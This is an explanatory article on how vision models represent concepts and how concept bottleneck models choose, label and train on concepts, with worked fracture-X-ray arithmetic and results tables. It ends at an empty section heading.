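# Concept embeddings in vision models and how concept bottleneck methods use them

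## How an image becomes vectors, and how vectors are tied to concepts

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a classifier that works in two steps. It first estimates how strongly each concept in a fixed list is present in the input, then computes the label from those estimates alone. A concept is a property that people can name and recognise in an image, such as the stripes on a zebra or a break in the outline of a bone. Most of the work concerns images. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann et al., 2026) surveyed more than 100 papers and found that over 80% dealt only with images. The design is appealing because a person can read the intermediate estimates, change any they disagree with and see how that affects the answer.

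But an image model contains only numbers, so the method depends on linking some of them to ideas people already have. The link is usually a concept embedding, a vector that represents a human concept. Researchers use that term for several different objects, and telling them apart requires a little geometry.

### From pixels to a feature vector

A digital image is a list of numbers. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, has three brightness values per pixel, or 150,528 in all. These raw values are a poor basis for comparing pictures because shifting an X-ray a few pixels to the left changes many of them, even though the bone is the same. A neural network called the backbone turns this list into a shorter, more useful one called the feature vector.

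Vision models commonly use one of two designs. A convolutional network such as ResNet slides small filters across the image, then more filters across the results, so that early layers respond to edges and later ones to larger arrangements. It then averages the final responses over all positions. A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into square patches, turns each patch into a vector, and mixes information between the patches layer by layer. A 224 × 224 pixel image gives 196 patches if each is 16 pixels wide. In the mid-sized version, ViT-B, the output vectors have 768 coordinates.

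Training sets the backbone's weights by reducing its errors on some task, such as naming the object in a photograph. Nobody specifies what each coordinate of the feature vector should represent, so the coordinates end up encoding whatever helped with the task. The backbone also discards much of the information in the image, and Knab and colleagues note that no later part of the model can recover it. For example, if the feature vector holds no trace of a hairline crack, concept scores computed from it can't reflect the crack.

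A feature vector with $d$ coordinates is a point in a $d$-dimensional space, and four notions from school geometry carry over:

- The distance between vectors $a$ and $b$ is $\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - b_i)^2}$. When it is small, the backbone represents the two images in nearly the same way.
- A direction is a vector of length 1. It fixes which way to go from the origin and leaves open how far.
- The dot product is $a \cdot b = \sum_i a_i b_i$. If $v$ is a direction, $a \cdot v$ measures how far $a$ extends along it.
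- The cosine is the dot product divided by both lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones.

The measures can give conflicting results. The vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) have a cosine of 1 but are 5 units apart. If every vector has length 1, the conflict disappears, because the dot product equals the cosine and the squared distance equals 2 minus twice the cosine.

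### Why a single coordinate seldom has a name

A coordinate, or the neuron that computes it, is often polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several things that people regard as unrelated. There may therefore not be one coordinate that rises with breaks in the bone's outline and another that rises with swelling. Anthropic (2023) recounted that one neuron in the image model Inception v1 responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* (2025) describes a neuron that is strongly active for circles, squares, pink and red, and only weakly active for triangles and blue objects.

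Geometry is part of the explanation. The architecture sets the coordinate axes, while training determines which directions carry information, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that these directions need not match the axes. Suppose that "break" lies along (0.8, 0.6) and "swelling" along (−0.6, 0.8). These directions are perpendicular, so the two concepts stay separate, but each coordinate responds to both. An image that shows both concepts at full strength sits at (0.2, 1.4). Its dot product with each direction is 1, which recovers the strength of each concept even though neither coordinate shows it alone. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) makes the same point generally, noting that rotating a set of perpendicular concept directions can make neurons polysemantic even in a model with spare capacity.

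Another proposed explanation is crowding. According to the superposition hypothesis, a model represents more concepts than it has coordinates, so it has to use directions that are not perpendicular. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives a small example in which three colours share two dimensions: red at (1, 0), green at (−1/2, √3/2) and blue at (−1/2, −√3/2). The dot product with the red direction is 1 for a red input and −1/2 for a green or blue one, so a threshold at zero separates red from the other two. When red and green occur together, their sum is (1/2, √3/2), whose dot product with each of their directions is only 1/2. All three colours together add up to zero, so none of them can be detected. The arrangement therefore works only if few of the concepts are present at once.

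Researchers dispute how much superposition there is. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still classes it as a hypothesis for large language models, because polysemantic neurons can have other causes. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) raises a stronger objection. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of Inception v1 were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100% were after later improvements to the architecture, with model size and training data unchanged. Smaller versions did not combine unrelated concepts in one neuron either; they had one neuron for cars in general where larger versions had neurons for particular kinds of car. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports a similar result for language models, where a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled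 cases. That figure covers only what a neuron adds to the output, though, and a neuron that adds one concept can still activate for unrelated inputs.

For someone building a CBM, this dispute matters less than one might expect. Even if Cammarata is right that most neurons in a good image model are legible, they will represent the categories that the training task rewarded, and training on everyday photographs creates little pressure to form a neuron for displaced bone fragments. A coordinate axis is also a direction, with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, so a search over all directions will find a concept whether or not it lies on an axis. For this reason, *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) puts neurons and directions in a common framework, as two kinds of unit that each yield one number per input, and counts CBMs among the methods that use directions.

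The choice of backbone affects how readable those directions are. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) extracted directions from six vision transformers with sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite a model's internal vectors as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. They showed people what activates a direction and asked them to click where it would be active in a new image. On a scale where 50 is chance, the median score was 86 for a ViT-B trained on ordinary class labels. Four newer general-purpose models scored between 71 and 80, and their performance on other tasks did not predict which scored higher, so the most accurate backbone is not necessarily the most readable.

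### Three things called a concept embedding

"Concept embedding" can mean a fixed direction in feature space, the vector of a phrase in a space shared by images and text, or a vector that the model computes for each image.

A concept direction is the same for every image. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, obtained such directions from examples. The analyst collects pictures that show the concept, such as striped textures, and a set of random pictures, and runs both sets through the network. A linear classifier learns to separate the two groups of internal vectors, and the vector perpendicular to its boundary is the concept direction, which the paper calls a concept activation vector. Some of the experiments used only about 30 pictures from a search engine. The analyst can then rank images by how much of the concept they show, using the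 cosine between each image's vector and the concept direction.

The analyst names such a direction, and nothing in the procedure guarantees that the name fits. The direction represents whatever distinguishes the chosen pictures from the others. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by a direction for "CEO", the top three showed pinstripes, presumably because the example pictures were full of suits and ties. They warn that even a randomly chosen set of pictures will produce a direction.

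A concept's vector can instead come from a phrase, using a vision-language model, which places images and texts in one shared vector space. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) presents one such model, CLIP, trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. CLIP has an image encoder, either a ResNet or a vision transformer, and a separate text encoder. A learned matrix for each encoder maps its output into the shared space, where CLIP scales every vector to length 1. Training on a batch of $N$ pairs raises the cosine similarity of the $N$ true pairs and lowers that of the $N^2 - N$ mismatched pairs. With the paper's batch size of 32,768, each step involves over a billion mismatched pairs.

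The vector of "an X-ray of a broken bone" then works as a concept direction, since it is fixed and its dot product with an image's vector gives a score. This direction comes from text instead of labelled X-rays, but it is only as good as the connection in the training data between those words and how such X-rays look. When Colin and colleagues used CLIP to compare people's written descriptions with matching image crops, the average cosines ranged from 0.13 to 0.35, while mismatched descriptions and images averaged 0.19. A cosine of 0.3 is therefore a good match on this scale and does not mean "30% likely".

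The remaining use of "concept embedding" is for a vector that varies from image to image. *Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022) introduced the concept embedding model (CEM), a variant of the CBM in which the network computes a separate vector for every concept in every image and uses all of these vectors to predict the label. Each vector is a per-image concept embedding. Two X-rays with broken outlines share a single concept direction for "break", because the direction belongs to the feature space, but their per-image embeddings for "break" can differ, perhaps according to where the break runs. The embeddings also give the label predictor more numbers than plain scores would. Three concepts with eight numbers each provide 24 numbers instead of three.

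### The concept bottleneck model

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, gave the design its name and its usual notation,

$$y = f(g(x)).$$

Here $x$ is the image and $y$ the predicted label. The concept encoder $g$ turns the image into $k$ scores, one for how strongly the model detects each concept. The label predictor $f$ turns these scores into a label. The backbone sits inside $g$, usually with a small extra layer that converts its feature vector into scores. If that layer is linear, its weights for each concept form a vector in feature space, so even the simplest CBM has a direction for each concept. People label the concepts in the training images. Developers can train $g$ and $f$ separately, one after the other, or together.

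The idea predates its name. In 2009, Kumar and colleagues recognised faces, and Lampert and colleagues identified animals, using attributes that people had chosen. Neural networks trained to predict labels directly from images soon became more accurate than these classifiers. According to Koh and colleagues, this left the impression that using readable concepts reduces performance.

Suppose a model labels an X-ray "fracture" or "healthy bone" from three concepts: a break in the bone's outline, a displaced fragment, and swelling. For one image, the concept encoder gives scores of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.7. The label predictor multiplies each score by a weight, then adds up the products and a constant called the bias. The sum is the logit $z$, which the function $1/(1+e^{-z})$ converts into a probability of fracture.

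| | Score | Weight | Contribution | Contribution with "break" set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break in the outline | 0.9 | 3 | 2.70 | 0 |
| Displaced fragment | 0.2 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Swelling | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Bias | | | −2.00 | −2.00 |
| Fracture logit | | | 1.45 | −1.25 |
| Probability of fracture | | | 0.81 | 0.22 |

The last column shows an intervention, in which a person replaces a predicted concept value with the value they believe is right and the model recomputes the label. For example, a radiologist who sees that the supposed break is a scratch on the image plate can set that score to 0, which lowers the predicted probability of fracture from 0.81 to 0.22. The table also shows that the model's prediction depended almost entirely on the break and very little on swelling, even though swelling was prominent in the image.

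Interventions work because the label depends on the image only through the concept scores. Koh and colleagues contrast this with a network that predicts both the concepts and the label from the same features. Such a network may accurately give "break" a score of 0.9, but changing that score has no effect on the label, because the label isn't computed from it.

An intervention changes a value inside the model, so its effect on the prediction doesn't show what causes a fracture. Swelling often accompanies a fracture without causing it, so a CBM can sensibly use swelling as evidence. Correcting a wrong swelling score can improve the prediction, but this doesn't imply that reducing the swelling in an injured wrist would heal the bone.

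The bottleneck reduces accuracy when the concept set is incomplete, meaning that it lacks some of the information needed to predict the label. For example, a growth plate (the band of cartilage near the end of a growing bone) can resemble a fracture line in a child's X-ray. If a child's healthy wrist and an adult's broken one both receive concept scores of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.7, the label predictor $f$ must predict the same label for both. Changing $f$ cannot fix this, because the scores do not include the information that distinguishes the two cases.

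The restriction can still fail through leakage, which is information in a concept's representation beyond the concept it is named after. Suppose many of the fracture images show a plaster cast and "cast" is not on the list. Joint training for label accuracy might then push the swelling score from 0.70 to 0.74 whenever a cast is visible, and a sufficiently flexible label predictor could use the difference. The score would still be labelled "swelling", and a radiologist who corrected it to the true value would remove the information about the cast along with the error. Knab and colleagues observe that an incomplete concept list makes leakage more likely, because information that the task needs but no concept covers can end up spread across the listed concepts.

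## Choosing the concepts and labelling the images

Before training a CBM, its developer has to choose a list of concepts and label each training image with the ones it shows. The concept encoder learns to reproduce these labels, including any errors, so their accuracy limits how far anyone can trust the concept scores.

### Where concepts come from

In some fields, experts already have a list of concepts. Koh and colleagues trained one of their models on 21,340 knee X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, which follows people who have the disease or are at high risk of it. Radiologists grade its severity by signs such as bone spurs and a narrowed gap between the bones, so these signs were the obvious concepts to use. Expert labelling takes specialists' time, though, and the Initiative limited how much it used. Two radiologists graded the severity in each X-ray, with a procedure for settling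 disagreements, but only one assessed most of the signs. The Initiative also recorded most of the signs only for patients who had reached the usual threshold for osteoarthritis in at least one knee. Following earlier work, Koh and colleagues counted the signs as absent in everyone else. The concepts could then hardly separate the two lowest grades, so the researchers merged those grades.

A cheaper option is a public dataset whose images already have attribute labels. The standard one for CBMs is CUB (Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011), which has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species and 312 yes-or-no attributes such as "black wing". AwA2, with 85 attributes for 50 kinds of animal, and CelebA, with 40 attributes for about 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces, are also used repeatedly. These labels cost nothing to reuse, but nobody chose the attributes for a particular CBM. AwA2 includes "fierce"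 and "solitary", which a photograph can't establish, and CelebA includes "attractive", which people will disagree about.

For a task without a dataset labelled with concepts, a developer can ask a language model which features distinguish the classes. This needs no specialist and yields long lists. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) reports 370, 723 and at least 2,000 concepts in three published methods for the CUB bird dataset, where Koh and colleagues used 112. Even after filtering, the lists contained "a Mohs hardness of 10", "a trackpad or mouse" and "loud, rasping voice". Some birds do have a loud, rasping voice, but a network given only a photograph can predict this only by recognising the species or something that goes with it, so the concept's score would reflect the species rather than the sound.

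Concepts can also come from the image model itself. A sparse autoencoder finds directions in the model's feature space, and a person or a model such as CLIP then names them. The developer can't request a specific concept this way, and the names may fit badly. In the user study for *CFM* (2026), a model that finds and names visual concepts, general concepts seemed less consistent than specific ones and were harder to name precisely. This approach also tends to find more concepts than the task needs, so *AnyBottle* (2026) builds its list one concept at a time, adding the one that best explains the bottleneck's current errors.

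The source of the concept list still matters once the model is in use. On a synthetic task about robots, *Measuring What Matters* (2026) found that correcting concepts made most models more accurate with the ideal concept set, but could make them less accurate with an automatically generated one.

### What a good set needs

A useful concept has to be visible in the images and common enough for a network to learn. Koh and colleagues started with 18 signs of osteoarthritis and dropped eight, including cysts, because each was absent from at least 95% of the training X-rays. There were too few positive examples to learn from, and keeping these signs made the severity predictions worse. The model therefore has no concept for cysts, even when they matter for a patient.

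Concepts also differ in how much they contribute. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, gives examples from animals: stripes are more informative about the species than having four legs, "black" already implies "dark colour", and a model can't reliably identify reptiles without "scales". Knab and colleagues add that the set of concepts must be sufficient for the task yet small enough for people to inspect. These demands conflict because the easiest way to make the set sufficient is to add concepts.

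Sufficiency has an exact form, called completeness. Write $Y$ for the label, $X$ for the image and $C$ for the concepts. A set is complete if

$$I(Y;X\mid C) = H(Y\mid C) - H(Y\mid X,C) \approx 0.$$

Here $H$ is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. A yes-or-no question whose answer is "yes" with probability $p$ has entropy $-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$, which is 1 bit for a fair coin toss and 0 when the answer is certain. The formula compares the uncertainty about the label given the concepts alone with the uncertainty given both the concepts and the image. If the two are equal, the image provides no information about the label beyond what the concepts already provide.

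Take 100 X-rays and the single concept "break". Radiologists mark a break in 40 of them, of which 36 are fractured. They mark none in the other 60, of which 6 are fractured. The best rule is to predict a fracture whenever there is a mark, which gets 36 + 54 = 90 images right. Within each group the labels split 90 to 10, so the remaining uncertainty is

$$H(Y\mid C) = -0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 = 0.469 \text{ bits}.$$

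With 42 fractures in 100 images, the uncertainty about the diagnosis is 0.981 bits without the concept, so "break" removes slightly more than half of it. If the image settles the diagnosis, $H(Y\mid X,C)$ is zero and the concept set lacks all 0.469 of the remaining bits. But some fractures don't show on an X-ray. If a perfect reader of the images would still have 0.1 bits of uncertainty, the concept set is missing only 0.369 bits, and no additional visual concept could remove the other 0.1.

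The same arithmetic shows which concept to add. Suppose the four healthy wrists with a marked break all belong to children and show a growth plate, while none of the 36 fractured ones does. Adding "growth plate" then separates the healthy wrists from the fractured ones in that group, raises the best accuracy to 94% and leaves 0.6 × 0.469 = 0.281 bits. Adding "interrupted outline" instead still leaves 0.469 bits, because radiologists would mark it on the same 40 images.

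With 112 yes-or-no concepts there are $2^{112}$ combinations, far too many to count cases in each. Researchers therefore tend to compare a CBM's accuracy with that of an unrestricted network. Espinosa Zarlenga notes that models with automatically produced concept lists are still less accurate than such networks, and infers that the lists are incomplete. This is plausible, but a gap can also arise if the model predicts the concepts badly or its label predictor is too simple. Espinosa Zarlenga considers incomplete lists normal in practice, since labels are expensive and nobody can foresee every concept a future task will require.

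### One label per class or one per image

An instance-level label records what a person saw in one image, while a class-level label applies to every image of a class. If "break" were a class-level label for fractures, it would apply even to an X-ray taken from an angle that hides the crack.

CUB's original labels were instance-level, meaning that they described individual images. Each came from one crowdworker who was not a bird expert, and some of the options were nearly synonymous, so one worker might call a belly red and another might call it rufous (reddish brown). Koh and colleagues dealt with this noise by majority voting. If more than half of the crow photographs had the label "black wing", they gave it to all crows. They then kept only the attributes present in at least 10 species, which reduced their number from 312 to 112.

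Voting works well when workers err independently. Suppose every bird of a species has visible black wings and each worker has a 20% chance of missing them. With 30 training photographs, about the number CUB has per species, the correct label fails to win a majority roughly once in 4,000 cases. But voting erases real differences between photographs of the same species. If only the males have a red throat and they make up 40% of the photographs, the vote removes the red-throat label from every photograph of the species. Koh and colleagues acknowledge such exceptions, which arise from sex, age and hidden body parts. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) found in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* that the class-level and per-image labels agree on only about 82% of image–concept pairs.

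Class-level labels also make a concept set look more complete than it is. If each species has a unique combination of labels, the labels identify the species and $I(Y;X\mid C)$ is zero, even for a photograph that shows only the bird's head. To study incomplete sets, researchers have to delete concepts. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), for example, uses 22 of the 112 CUB concepts and 9 of the 85 AwA2 concepts.

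Class-level labels take far less work to collect. AwA2 needs only 85 × 50 = 4,250 of them, however many photographs it contains, whereas instance-level labels for 112 concepts on all the CUB images come to about 1.3 million. However, checking a prediction about a particular patient requires instance-level labels, because they describe that patient's own image. The knee X-rays are labelled this way, so two knees with the same severity grade can be labelled with different signs.

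### Doubt and error among annotators

A yes-or-no label doesn't record how sure the annotator was. CUB's workers could add "guessing", "probably" or "definitely", but Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023) show in *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* that such marks are ambiguous. "Probably" might mean 60% or 90%, and an annotator who marks a beak shape "probably" may be hesitating between two shapes or among all of them. When the researchers gave the marks to a trained model as corrections, its accuracy sometimes changed dramatically depending on the number they substituted for "probably".

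They then collected more precise labels for a dataset called CUB-S. 89 online participants each labelled two birds on all 28 groups of attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape, by dragging bars to show how likely each option was. This produced 4,984 soft labels, which are probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers. Most participants were reasonably well calibrated, meaning that the options they rated at 70% were correct about 70% of the time, though many easy zeros, such as a 0% chance that a bird was purple, helped their scores. Participants tended to rate unlikely options too low and likely ones too high, perhaps because leaving an option out or rounding up to 100% takes less effort. Their answers were compared with the average of the original labels for each species, so some of the apparent error comes from participants who described the individual photograph more accurately than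 that average did.

Training on soft labels helps models somewhat in handling uncertain corrections. In a simulated task with handwritten digits, models trained on moderately uncertain labels handled these corrections better, but too much uncertainty in training hurt performance. With the real answers in CUB-S, training on soft labels recovered only part of the lost accuracy.

### What wrong labels do to a CBM

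*An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, Mun and colleagues, 2025) measured the damage from wrong concept labels by flipping each label at random with a fixed probability before training.

| Concept labels flipped | CUB concept accuracy | CUB species accuracy | AwA2 animal accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96.5% | 74.3% | 86.5% |
| 20% | 91.6% | 50.4% | 82.3% |
| 40% | 85.4% | 4.0% | 41.9% |

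Only about a fifth of CUB's concept labels are positive, so a model that always predicted "absent" would score about 80%, and a concept accuracy of 85.4% is only about five points better. The flips also weaken the signal quickly. With flip probability $\gamma$, a concept is labelled present in a share $1-\gamma$ of the images where it is present and a share $\gamma$ of those where it is absent. The difference between these shares is $1-2\gamma$, which falls from 1 without noise to 0.6 at 20% noise and 0.2 at 40%.

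The losses were concentrated in about 23% of the concepts, which lost more accuracy than average. At 40% noise, the model predicted these correctly only 39.6% of the time, against 98.6% for the rest. For 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts that counted most towards the label all belonged to this group. The noise also harmed the label predictor. When Park and colleagues replaced every predicted concept with its correct value, the model trained at 40% noise reached 53.1% label accuracy, compared with 99.8% for the one trained on clean labels.

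Their fix during training is sharpness-aware minimisation, which searches for network weights that can change slightly without increasing the error much. It raised CUB species accuracy from 50.4% to 54.2% at 20% noise, but only from 4.0% to 5.0% at 40%.

*Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) changes the training loss instead. If the model assigns probability $p$ to the recorded label, the usual loss, binary cross-entropy, pushes the concept's logit towards that label with strength $1-p$. Concept preference optimization (CPO) draws a value at random from the model's prediction and updates the model only if that value differs from the recorded label. This happens with probability $1-p$, so the average push is $(1-p)^2$.

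The new push is never stronger than the old one, so noise shifts the training updates less, as Penaloza and colleagues prove. Their proof concerns the absolute size of the shift. If the model correctly doubts a wrong label and gives it $p=0.1$, the push falls only from 0.9 to 0.81, while for a correct label at $p=0.9$ it falls from 0.1 to 0.01. Because wrong labels keep most of their push, the case for CPO rests mainly on its results.

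Those results are good. On CUB without added noise, CPO raised species accuracy from 75.3% to 80.0%. The researchers also flipped labels according to the workers' stated confidence: 10% of the most confident labels, 20% of the next group, and so on. This is closer to real error than uniform flipping, and here the ordinary CBM reached 73.3% and the CPO version 79.3%. Concept quality didn't always improve along with the label, however. On CelebA without added noise, label accuracy rose from 28.3% to 31.0%, but the concept AUC fell from 0.873 to 0.857. (AUC is the probability that an image with the concept gets a higher score than one without it.)

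Both studies flipped labels at random. Random errors partly cancel out over many images, but a mistake that workers share does not. If every worker calls rufous bellies red, the model will learn that usage, and neither repair can detect it.

### Labels from foundation models

Foundation models, large networks trained on broad data for many uses, can replace the annotators as well as write the concept list. Debole and colleagues' 2025 study tested three of them: CLIP, Grounding DINO, which detects objects that match a phrase, and LLaVA, a chat model that accepts images. The models used the datasets' own concept lists, so the study tested only their labelling. The third dataset, Shapes3d, contains computer-drawn objects, with concepts such as "red wall" and "small object". In each cell of the table below, the first number is precision, the share of "present" labels that are correct, and the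 second is recall, the share of present concepts that the model finds. Both are averages over concepts.

| | Shapes3d | CelebA | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
| LLaVA | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

The models did worst on the artificial scenes, although a child would find these images the easiest. Debole and colleagues suspect that the scenes differ too much from the training data, since the colours and shapes must have been familiar. The high scores on CUB also need careful interpretation. The question to LLaVA began by naming the bird's species, and the reference labels were assigned to each species rather than each photograph, so the model could answer from general knowledge about the species without finding the feature in the image.

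These models are no longer recent, and Debole and colleagues left out larger ones because of the compute they need. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) suggests that compute is still a constraint. In its test, a multimodal language model that was first shown example images of each concept matched CUB's labels 74.00% of the time when it judged one image at a time and 69.46% when it judged 25 in a grid. Judging one image at a time was too expensive for most uses. CUB's own labels are noisy, so both figures are only rough measures of the model's accuracy.

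A CBM trained on poor concept labels can still predict the final label well, so a developer who checks only the final answer can miss the problem. *Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026) reports that a CBM trained on concept labels from CLIP had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.96 on the Shapes3d task, compared with 0.99 for one trained on true concept labels. For the concepts themselves, the scores were 0.57 and 0.99.

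Their remedy is to have people label the concepts in only 340 images. A statistical model called a Gaussian process then estimates the concepts in every other image from its labelled neighbours in the backbone's feature space. The influence of a neighbour at distance $d$ is proportional to $\exp(-d^2/2\rho^2)$, where the method learns the range $\rho$ from the data. The method uses the uncertainty of the estimates to decide which concepts to ask people about next. The table gives F1 scores for the concepts, including those in Derma, a set of about 10,000 images of skin lesions.

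| | Best of three methods without human labels | 340 images, CLIP features | 340 images, DINOv3 features | CBM with all human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3d | 0.57 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| CelebA | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| CUB | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Derma | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.65 |

For CUB, 340 images are 7% of the training set and require at most 38,000 answers, compared with about 540,000 for the full set. The skin lesion results are the most informative for medical use, because methods without human labels did worst there and a few hundred expert labels matched full supervision. Much of the benefit comes from the labels themselves. With features from DINOv3, a backbone trained only on images, a linear classifier trained on labelled images did at least as well as the Gaussian process on CelebA and Derma. The linear classifier is therefore the sensible method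 to try first.

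## Training a model with one score per concept

A developer who has a concept list and labelled images can turn almost any image classifier into a CBM. Koh and colleagues give one layer of the network exactly $k$ outputs, one for each concept, and add a term to the training loss that pushes each output towards the label of its concept. The layers up to and including this one form the concept encoder $g$, and the rest form the label predictor $f$.

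For knee X-rays, *Concept Bottleneck Models* starts from ResNet-18, a small convolutional network already trained to classify everyday photographs. It retrains the last 12 convolutional layers and adds a layer with 10 outputs, one for each sign of osteoarthritis. A small network with two hidden layers of 50 units computes the severity grade from those 10 numbers. For birds, it uses a larger network, Inception-v3, with 112 concept outputs and a single linear layer that turns them into a score for each of 200 species.

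### Three ways to train the two parts

Let $x^{(i)}$, $c^{(i)}$ and $y^{(i)}$ be the image, concept labels and final label of training example $i$. The loss $L_{C_j}$ measures the error on concept $j$, and $L_Y$ measures the error on the final label. Independent training chooses $g$ and $f$ to minimise two separate sums:

$$\sum_{i,j} L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x^{(i)}),\,c_j^{(i)}\big)\quad\text{and}\quad\sum_i L_Y\big(f(c^{(i)}),\,y^{(i)}\big).$$

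The label predictor learns from the true concept labels and receives predicted ones only once the model is in use. Sequential training fits the encoder in the same way, freezes it, and then fits $f$ to the encoder's outputs by minimising $\sum_i L_Y(f(g(x^{(i)})),y^{(i)})$. Joint training adjusts both parts at once to minimise

$$\sum_i\Big[L_Y\big(f(g(x^{(i)})),\,y^{(i)}\big)+\lambda\sum_j L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x^{(i)}),\,c_j^{(i)}\big)\Big].$$

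Independent, sequential and joint training differ in how far the encoder and the label predictor can adapt to each other. Suppose 20 of 100 X-rays show a displaced fragment and all 20 are fractured, while 20 of the other 80 are also fractured. The encoder marks a fragment in 16 of the first 20 but also in 16 of the other 80, four of which are fractured. An independently trained label predictor treats a mark as near-certain evidence of a fracture, because every image the radiologists labeled with a fragment was fractured. A sequentially trained one is fitted to the encoder's marks, and only 20 of the 32 marked images are fractured, so it gives a mark less weight. In joint training, the label loss also changes the encoder. This can reduce the mistakes that matter most for the diagnosis, but it can also change the fragment score for reasons unrelated to fragments, which is a source of leakage.

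*Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) recommends sequential training as a compromise, since the label predictor trains on the kind of input it will later receive. This holds only if the encoder makes similar mistakes on training images and new images, but a large network often fits its training images much better than new ones.

In joint training, the weight $\lambda$ sets the balance between the concept loss and the label loss. At $\lambda=0$, the concept labels have no effect and the result is an ordinary classifier. As $\lambda$ grows, the concept loss dominates the encoder's training and the result approaches the sequential model. Koh and colleagues chose the value that gave the best label accuracy while keeping concept accuracy high, which was 1 for knees and 0.01 for birds. Because the formula adds up the losses of all the concepts, the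 weight of the average concept loss relative to the label loss is $\lambda$ times the number of concepts. This weight is 10 for knees, with 10 concepts, and 1.12 for birds, with 112. Values of $\lambda$ from tasks with different numbers of concepts are therefore not comparable.

No scheme has become standard. *Explainable Visual Anomaly Detection via Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) compared all three on photographs of industrial products and chose joint training, which did about as well as independent training and slightly better on one measure. *What Truly Grounds a Concept?* (2026) combines two schemes by training both parts jointly, then freezing the encoder and refitting a linear label predictor.

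### What the label predictor receives

For a yes-or-no concept, the encoder computes a logit $z$ and converts it to a probability $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. The label predictor can receive either. Koh and colleagues used logits in their joint bird model and got a species error of 19.9%, against 22.4% with probabilities. They suspect that $\sigma$ makes training harder because it flattens large values. Its slope is 0.105 at a logit of 2 but only 0.0025 at a logit of 6, so hardly any of the label loss's gradient reaches the encoder through a concept whose logit is far from zero. Probabilities are easier to correct, however, because a concept that is present can be set to 1, while no logit value naturally stands for "present".

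Both are soft scores. A hard CBM gives the label predictor only zeros and ones. The simplest way is to round each probability, but Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, average over the possible combinations of concepts instead:

$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_{c} p(y\mid c)\,p(c\mid x).$$

If the X-ray from the earlier example has probabilities of 0.9 for a break, 0.2 for a displaced fragment and 0.7 for swelling, the soft model, with the same weights as before, gives a fracture probability of 0.81. Rounding the concepts to 1, 0 and 1 gives 0.82, and averaging over all eight combinations of concept values gives 0.77. For longer concept lists, Havasi and colleagues approximate the average with 200 random draws.

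Hard values limit leakage, because a label predictor that receives only 0 or 1 can't exploit the difference between 0.70 and 0.74. But they complicate joint training. A small change in a logit usually leaves the rounded value unchanged, so the training algorithm gets no indication of which way to move the logit. Havasi and colleagues avoid the problem by training the parts independently. *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues, 2024) trains them jointly with a straight-through estimator, which computes the prediction from zeros and ones but calculates the weight updates as if the values varied smoothly.

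It is uncertain how much hard values reduce accuracy. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (Seokhun Park, 2026) compared soft and hard models with the same encoder and found the hard ones only 0.3 to 1.3 percentage points less accurate on three image datasets. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found a larger gap on CUB, with 73.0% accuracy for probabilities and 67.1% for values thresholded at 0.5. In Havasi and colleagues' experiments, the hard model beat some of the soft ones, but it also had a hidden layer in its label predictor and trained for 150 passes through the data instead of 60, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of hard values.

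The label predictor can be linear or nonlinear. A linear predictor has one weight per concept and class, so a person can read each concept's contribution directly, although 112 concepts and 200 species make 22,400 weights. A nonlinear predictor can represent combinations, such as bone spurs counting for more when the joint space is also narrow, but no single weight shows what a concept contributes. On the knee X-rays, replacing the small network with a linear layer gave similar accuracy, but corrections helped less, and Koh and colleagues could not explain why.

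### Accuracy in the 2020 experiments

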